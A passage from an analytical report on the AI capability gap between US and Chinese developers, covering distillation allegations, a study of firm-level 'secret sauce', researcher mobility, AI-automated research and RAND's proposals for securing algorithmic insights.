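| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Best available, September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its 2026 figure suggests that open models were catching up. The four-month end of its range comes from short tasks that test one skill at a time. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, the lag was nearly seven months. AISI also warned that the result did not predict whether open models could match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure of six to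 seven months, from different tests, is consistent with that warning.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, led some people to conclude that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which produces the parts of software that users see. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 scored only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems.

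The hacking results were also mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required a working exploit, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on about 20. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six.

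By autumn 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed US ones varied widely. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Some of the disagreement arises because one estimate is a percentage and the other is a length of time. Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5 scored 163. That 5-point gap is 3 percent of the score, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

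### Why a capability lag is not an idea lag

A follower can learn a technique long before it releases a model that uses it. In a footnote to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a writer at Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of OpenAI's o1 announcement. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than five months after o1-preview. If the hearsay is true, product development accounted for nearly all of that lag.

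Leaders also hold models back for safety or commercial reasons, which makes them look closer to their rivals than they are. Part of a follower's lag is training time. If a final training run takes three months, a company that learned every detail of a rival's method on release day would still be three months behind. So a four-month lag may include very little time spent working out the idea.

A follower can get most of the way to a leader's result with only partial knowledge of the method. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. It scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2. But followers still need to do research of their own. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more compute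 for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply take finished methods from the leaders.

The choice of benchmark can make a gap almost disappear. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 the same tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition maths (%) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software (%) | 75.3 | 81.0 |
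| ExploitBench, building exploits (%) | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (%) | 41.7 | 78.0 |

The two models score nearly the same on the maths and science tests, partly because both are close to the maximum. The largest gap is on PortBench, the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so developers can't have trained on it. But training on public tests can't fully explain why the gaps differ, since ExploitBench is public and also shows a large gap. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

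Open developers have a reason to concentrate on well-known benchmarks, because they want to look close behind the leaders. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks this explains a little of their standing but that their models are still strong. He also describes how developers can catch up by buying training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, rather than through ideas or copied outputs. American labs pay enormous sums for these environments, and trailing developers later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects open models to struggle more as the important tasks move to fields such as law and accounting, where less training material is public.

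Developers with less compute lag behind even when everyone has the same ideas. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But a developer with less compute can still get close. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 2 points lower.

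These lags don't measure how quickly the follower could progress alone. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data and those that come from American sources, such as smuggled chips, purchased environments and the outputs of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of what they get from American sources, so the gap might not close at the rate that current lags imply.

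### How much distillation closes the gap

A company that trains its model on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation, can be only a short time behind the rival in capability without knowing how the rival trained its model.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* collects evidence on how much compute developers save by training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on about 800,000 examples generated by R1, each roughly 5,000 tokens long, for a total of about 4 billion tokens.

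| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options. Judged by MATH alone, distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude, but judged by GPQA the reduction is only a few-fold. Other evidence also suggests a few-fold reduction. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the tokens, though other improvements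 probably contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seems to be several times smaller than GPT-5, but people preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Leaders can keep their best models private, and a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons reliably across many kinds of task. Epoch acknowledges that this is a cautious guess from patchy evidence, but it fits the lags, since followers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed within months of them without overtaking them.

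Distillation is a standard technique, so the allegations concern scale and deception. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms in February 2026 and added Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, puts the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million of these to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When a new Claude model was released, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

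Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. If they are right, some of the firms collected enough data to matter. On the rough assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 billion.

The number of exchanges each firm made doesn't match its results very well. Moonshot made about an eighth as many as Alibaba and then released Kimi K3, the strongest open model of the summer. Analysts have also looked for signs of distillation in the words that models overuse, and some think DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But people have speculated in a similar way that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data, so this evidence is weak. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't show how much of a model's improvement came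 from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering. The same problem arose in the earlier dispute over DeepSeek-R1.

### The "secret sauce" study

A company's secrets might also show up as better performance from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and corrected them for guessing. They estimated each model's training compute as 6ND, from its parameters and training tokens, and fitted this equation:

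ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

y is the model's score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. C is training compute, so β measures the effect of scale. δ is the average gain for models released in the same period, which captures progress that everyone shares. ν is the average advantage of the developer, the "secret sauce", and ε is whatever remains, which is specific to the model.

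β came out at 0.789. A model that scores 30 percent would therefore score about 49 percent with ten times the compute. The same number converts the other effects into compute. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first period, October 2022 to September 2023, at equal compute. The increase in compute that would have had the same effect is:

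10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

Shared progress therefore multiplied effective compute by 7.5 in about a year and a half. The same calculation gives each developer's advantage over small developers.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
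| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The top firms include Nvidia and Microsoft, which did well with small models, rather than the firms best known for leading models. The firm effect includes anything that makes a model better for its compute, such as good data or distillation, which means training on a larger model's outputs. The formula counts only the model's own compute, so a distilled model looks very efficient. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that none differs significantly from zero. For OpenAI, one standard error either way gives a range of 1.4 to 79 times.

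Across all 809 models, model-specific factors explained 47 percent of the variation in scores, scale 32 percent, firm effects 14 to 18 percent, and shared progress only a few percent. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release date, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so even firms with good methods don't get consistent results from them.

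Mertens and colleagues then break down two changes over time, measured in log-odds. One is the improvement in the best model, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the shift to smaller models that can score at least 15 percent, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 | −1.4 |
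| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Firm effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed. By the study's estimate, scale explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Among the small models, compute fell 50-fold while scores rose slightly, and shared progress and firms' own know-how contributed about equally to offsetting the drop in compute.

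The data have several weaknesses. Companies don't publish the compute of their largest closed models, so 16 of the figures are one website's estimates, although the main results held without them. Many of the 809 models are variants of others, and 770 of the models in the main source derive from 211 base models. The data stop in March 2025, and the study leaves out reasoning models because the researchers could not measure the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten reasoning models they had dropped, scale still mattered most at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

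### Whether secrets matter at the frontier

These results could mean that secrets matter little at the frontier and the company with the most chips wins. Mertens and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that no firm or country is likely to stay in front without better access to compute. The results could also mean that firms do have valuable know-how, but spending has grown so fast that it hides the effect of that know-how.

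The second interpretation is better, mainly because the 80 to 90 percent figure concerns why the best model of 2025 was better than the best model of 2023, not why one company's model was better than a rival's. All the leading companies greatly increased their compute over that time, so compute can explain most of the improvement without explaining why one company is ahead of another at a given time. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher six months later.

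The study's results for large models support the same conclusion. Among the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute, β was 0.467, compared with 0.789 for the full sample. With a β of 0.467, GPT-4.5's extra compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of improvement instead of all of them. The gap between OpenAI and Meta in this group (2.726 against 2.028) would be equivalent to about a 31-fold difference in compute. Sixty-one models are too few to make that estimate reliable, but it doesn't support the idea that know-how stops mattering at scale.

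Leaving out reasoning models also excludes the most important new method of the period. The index rose more than twice as fast with reasoning models as without them, and DeepSeek spent a few hundred thousand dollars to train an existing model to reason.

The leads have been short, which counts in favour of the first interpretation. Compute budgets for leading models grow about 4.2-fold a year, so a lasting tenfold advantage in efficiency would equal about 19 months of growth in rivals' spending. No company with a similar budget has been that far behind, and Google and OpenAI have passed each other within weeks. Either the leading companies have different secrets of about equal value, or a good secret spreads to the others within a few months.

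## Individual researchers and what moves with them, 2015 to 2026

A secret can reach a rival within months when somebody who knows it changes jobs. Employers act as if this matters a great deal. In 2025, competition for talent pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Such sums could make sense even if no researcher is irreplaceable. If one person made a company's compute 2 percent more productive for a year, and the company spent $10 billion a year on compute, the gain would be worth $200 million.

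### Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer is the best case for the view that individuals matter. He co-wrote six of the 23 papers behind the innovations that Cottier and colleagues traced, including the transformer paper. *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, also credits him with mixture of experts and multi-query attention. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The technique is older than Shazeer's work on it, but he and his colleagues made it practical for large language models in 2017.

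Multi-query attention saves memory when a model generates text. The 2017 transformer has eight attention heads, and each needs its own keys and values for every earlier word. If all eight share one set, the model stores an eighth as many keys and values.

In 2020 Shazeer helped build Meena, a chatbot that scored better than similar ones, but Google thought it too risky to release. He left the next year and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, a Google colleague. The start-up raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, and people downloaded its app more than 1.7 million times in the first week. Its main problems were the cost of running its models and pressure over unsafe content, and having one of the field's best inventors did not solve them.

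The effect of Shazeer's departure is hard to see in Google's models. PaLM, released the year after he left, used multi-query attention and his formula for the layers between attention steps, because he had published both. But Google lost someone who wanted to put a chatbot on the market, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google released anything like it.

In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer returned to Google to help lead its Gemini models. He stayed for 22 months, which works out to about $120 million a month, although the money also paid for the technology and the colleagues who came with him. Citing The Information, 龙 wrote in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父* that Shazeer led pretraining for the new generation of Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index 15 months after his return. He probably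 helped, but Google DeepMind also had a large staff and more computing capacity than almost any other developer.

On 17 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on new architectures and improve the transformer. Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). Markets were falling worldwide at about the same time, so the departures may explain only part of the drop.

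By then Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, Kahn wrote, and Google was releasing them more slowly than Anthropic. Gemini slipped while Shazeer was still helping lead it, so his presence wasn't enough to keep Google in front. Current and former staff blamed a slow, cautious bureaucracy, much the same complaint Shazeer reportedly made before he left the first time.

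OpenAI gains his skill as an inventor and his knowledge of how Google trains Gemini. Trade-secret law restricts what he may pass on, but he will still remember which experiments failed, and that could save OpenAI from repeating them. His knowledge of Google's current methods will go out of date fairly quickly, so OpenAI is probably paying mainly for his skill, which will last longer.

### Groups that moved

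A group can take more with it than one person can. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series*). He left in the winter after GPT-3 appeared and co-founded Anthropic. Several of his co-authors on OpenAI's scaling-law paper left with him, including Tom Brown, who was also lead author on the GPT-3 paper. About 16 months later, they published their own work on human feedback, using a model more than twice the size of any that EleutherAI had built from the same public papers.

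Experience was only part of the difference, since Anthropic could also raise money for compute. But its founders had already made the expensive mistakes while OpenAI was paying, so they knew how a large training run can go wrong. They could also hire people who wanted to work with them.

OpenAI did well after Anthropic's founders left, because their remaining colleagues also knew how to train large models. The founding of Anthropic therefore added a leading developer without eliminating one. If the same people had left in 2018, before anyone else at OpenAI had that knowledge, the damage would probably have been much greater.

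In 2025 Meta tried to build such a group by hiring individuals for a new superintelligence lab and offering them enormous pay packages. Kahn reported that Google responded by giving some of its researchers stock options that vest faster. Meta had enough compute, but Google or OpenAI made every model that led Epoch AI's index from November 2025 to March 2026, and Kahn did not name Meta among the companies ahead of Google in June 2026.

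This is weak evidence that buying talent doesn't work, because a new lab needs time to design, train and release a model. It fits the idea that a team that has trained models together is worth more than a group of equally good people who haven't.

Jumper's move to Anthropic differs from the earlier cases because AlphaFold's secrets were not worth much by 2026. Academics had built a similar system years earlier. Anthropic wants to do more in biology, and Jumper knows which biological problems AI can solve and what data they need. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, doubts that he left Google for money and thinks he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. If so, Google's loss is better evidence of its priorities than of one researcher's value.

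Another DeepMind veteran, the reinforcement learning expert David Silver, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had left again by June. With this much movement between companies, a general method is unlikely to stay in one of them for long.

### DeepSeek's home-trained team

DeepSeek got close to the leading developers with a team whose members had mostly never worked outside China. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five major papers and found that nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had some American experience, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States (Johnston and Zegart, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications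 for US Innovation*).

The two researchers repeated the count, which by then covered seven papers and 356 authors, after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. They could trace affiliations for 271 authors, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions (Hoover Institution, 2026). Among all 356, the share would be 41 percent if the other 85 had all worked abroad and 65 percent if none had.

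Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers. Only ten of them are known to have had purely Chinese careers, so the people at the centre of DeepSeek may have more foreign experience than the rest. The 2025 study also found 31 people on every paper it covered. If both studies used the same rule, these must be the same 31, because adding papers can only shrink the group that appears on all of them. That would mean nobody in the core group stopped contributing during the company's rise, which would be unusual at an American lab, although author lists sometimes include people who have just left.

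The Hoover Institution study warns that the 80 researchers with American affiliations, most of whom are now in China, carry methods they learned in the United States. They did learn to do research there, but a year at an American university would have taught them little about how OpenAI trains its models, the know-how that OpenAI's former staff took to Anthropic. DeepSeek more likely relied on published papers, open software and years of its own experiments, as the history of R1 suggests. Even so, V4 was months behind the best American models.

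### Where the top researchers work

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to one widely quoted measure from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares in the first two rows of the table.

| Measure | 2022 (%) | 2025 (%) |
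|---|---|---|
| Top researchers who work in China | 27.1 | 40.6 |
| Top researchers who work in the United States | 46.4 | 34.2 |
| Top researchers with a first degree from China | 46 | 57 |
| Chinese-educated top researchers who work in China | 57 | 69 |

A "top" researcher is anyone who co-wrote a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced about 10,280 of them, or 40 percent, from first degree to current employer. They took the career histories from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers enter their own histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 2022 edition of the study used a much smaller random sample.

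The last two rows help explain the first. Multiplying them gives the share of all top researchers who studied in China and stayed there, which rose from 26 percent (0.46 × 0.57) to 39 percent (0.57 × 0.69). If the proportion who stayed had remained at 57 percent, the share would have risen 6 points instead of 13. About half of China's gain therefore came from educating a larger proportion of top researchers, and half from keeping a larger proportion of those it educated.

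The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses, with a net gain of 2,145 in the 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every American-educated researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-educated ones worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Researchers who have already moved tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers from the 2019 conference. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one six years later.

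These numbers are a better guide to who publishes than to who builds the leading models. Google was the top employer in 2022, and Peking University and Tsinghua University held the top two places in 2025. Google began restricting its papers in that period, and researchers who don't publish drop out of the sample. The Economist noted in *China is winning the AI talent race* that America's best people increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion.

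About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree. Among people who contributed to GPT-5, only 15 percent have a Chinese degree of any kind, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). The article also cites a leaked list in which half of Meta's first superintelligence team came from China. NeurIPS therefore represents some companies' staff much better than others'.

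### How many people know how

Executives and journalists often say that only a few people can build a leading model, but they rarely give a number. Curi describes "a small cadre" of researchers with great influence over their employers, without saying how many there are. The available figures measure something slightly different.

| Group | People | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to copy GPT-3 with $10 million of compute | 4 | Cottier, a judgement based on interviews |
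| Core team for Meta's copy of GPT-3 | 11 | Cottier, from a case study |
| Core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 | 18 of about 190 | DeepSeek's own credits |
| "Foundational" contributors to o1 | 21 of 168 | OpenAI's own credits |
| Authors of all seven major DeepSeek papers | 31 of 356 | Johnston and Zegart, from author lists |

Most of these groups built one part of a model or copied a known result. A company at the frontier needs people who know how to run pretraining, post-training, data collection and the underlying software. If each of these four areas needs a core group of 20 to 30 people, roughly 80 to 120 people at each leading company hold the key know-how. This is only a rough guess, and some people would belong to more than one group. Companies choose whom to credit, and a credit doesn't show that someone could rebuild the system elsewhere.

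The same guess applied to five leading companies gives 400 to 600 people across the field, and former employees add more. A thief or a recruiter needs only some of them, but a company that wants to keep its methods secret needs nearly all of them to stay silent.

### When AI systems do the research

All these counts are based on the assumption that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. The company said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

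An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI said people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

Agents may already be replacing one kind of tacit knowledge. Teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because coding agents are good at finding faults in the company's internal systems. New employees who can ask an agent depend less on experienced colleagues, so a company loses less when one of those colleagues resigns. The agent also relies on internal code and records that departing engineers can't take with them, so this know-how is harder to move than what people remember.

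Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It acknowledged that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

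Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each attempt's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer well to full-size models.

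Choosing what to work on is the hardest part to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion over the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. The improvement is informative, but the 64 percent isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when they had chosen badly.

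Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, since most progress is incremental and ideas that change the field arrive years apart. Shazeer worked on both of its examples of such ideas, the transformer and mixture-of-experts models. If Anthropic is right, automation will first replace the routine work around people like Shazeer, and a few of them will direct much more of that work than before. Their pay suggests that employers expect this. Breakthroughs could then become more concentrated among a few people for a while, even as the average researcher becomes easier to replace.

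Compute limits how many experiments those people can run, and OpenAI said it may become a bigger constraint as others ease. In August 2026, the company moved compute between models after evidence emerged that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI tracked, compute for Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent and compute for other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using only about a quarter of the total, which fell by about 2 percent. One week is too short to show whether the substitute work was as valuable.

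Access to unreleased models is a separate advantage. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its outside users did, and every developer can use its newest model in research before competitors can. Public models are enough for some research, but a leading developer whose private model is much better at research could pull ahead by using it to build the next one. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of code and experiments.

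In November Amodei announced an experiment that limits this advantage slightly. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposed that reaching extreme capabilities might take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

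Even those sums probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait and lose only the new model's advantage over it. The rule also doesn't limit the computing capacity Anthropic can use in the meantime. Open-weight models trailed the leaders by four months or more in 2026, so a fourteen-day wait would give rivals little chance to catch up.

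## Keeping ideas secret, 2022 to 2026

A developer that keeps its best model private also has to keep the methods behind it private, and methods are much harder to guard than the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, deliberately addresses the easier problem of how to stop someone from stealing the weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

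RAND focused on weights partly because losing them would do so much damage. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone with a copy of a model like it could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, with nobody monitoring its use. Weights are also easier to protect. They take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Weights have still leaked, and RAND cited cases involving models from Meta and the French firm Mistral.

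RAND left out the model's design, which is small enough for an engineer to remember and which many more employees need to know. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 670 gigabytes, while the attention formula at the centre of the transformer fits on one line.

### Ideas as something to protect

A second RAND team addressed the security of ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other useful qualities. The definition covers improvements to pretraining, post-training and the way a finished model runs. It excludes weights, raw data and anything already public, such as the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights.

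A thief with the necessary chips and engineers can use a stolen training method in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

Four characteristics determine how hard an insight is to protect:

- **Size:** a trick that takes two sentences to explain is harder to protect than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access:** the more employees need the insight for their work, the more ways it can get out.
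- **Location:** an insight may exist in code, documents, slides or only in people's heads, and often in several of these at once.
- **Observability:** outsiders can sometimes work out a method from a product's behaviour or speed.

How much a thief would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long it lasts before a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it, and this largely determines whether the insight is worth guarding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe both characteristics as unrelated to security, which is fair if security means only how hard an idea is to steal.

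They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop pointed out that an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

### The four breakthroughs as secrets

None of the four breakthroughs stayed secret for long, mostly because their developers published or sold them. The table applies the RAND characteristics to each one. The rediscovery times are rough judgements of how long others would have taken to find each breakthrough if its developers had kept it secret.

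| Breakthrough | Smallest useful leak | Who had to know | What outsiders could notice | Time to rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | A formula and a diagram | Eight inventors, then anyone writing code to train or run the model | Better translations | One to two years |
| Scaling laws | A few exponents | The people planning training runs | Unusually large models | About six months |
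| Human feedback | A few sentences | Researchers, engineers and, in part, about 40 labellers | A model that follows instructions | One to three years |
| Reasoning training | One or two sentences | Up to 168 credited researchers | Long pauses and much better maths scores | About a year |

Google could probably have hidden the transformer for a while. Users would have seen better translations, which could have had many causes. But engineers can't train or run a model efficiently without knowing its design, so the number of people who knew would have grown with every product that used it. Secrecy would also have deprived Google of some outside work that it learned from, such as the first published pretrained transformer, which came from OpenAI.

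Scaling laws are the most likely of the four to stay within a small, closed group, because few people decide how large a training run should be. They also take little compute to rediscover, as the Rosenfeld team's small models showed, but an idea can still go undiscovered for a long time because nobody is looking for it. The correction to OpenAI's advice on dividing a compute budget took over two years to appear, and DeepMind could have kept that saving to itself.

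Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a thief who obtained the core techniques for training on human feedback before their publication in 2017. They argue that the thief could have dramatically improved any large language model the thief was able to train, and that the advantage would have compounded with each generation. This probably overstates the theft's value at the time, because no language model in 2017 was good enough to be worth training this way, and the method had been public for three years by the time GPT-3 existed.

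The RAND team gives reasoning training as an example of an insight that outsiders notice easily. Rivals learned from the announcement of o1 which approach worked, and OpenAI could have kept that secret only by not selling the model. Details such as how long to let answers get and how far each update may change the model were easier to hide, and DeepSeek had to work them out for itself.

These cases suggest that secrecy works better for details than for ideas, especially once a product is on sale. A company can hide how it cleans its data, which settings it uses and which experiments failed. Failed experiments may be the easiest to hide, because nothing in the product reveals them.

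### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. They took the attacker categories from the 2024 report on model weights, which ranks attackers by their people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | How the company divides information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No division, only standard precautions |
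| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments with access lists and monitoring |
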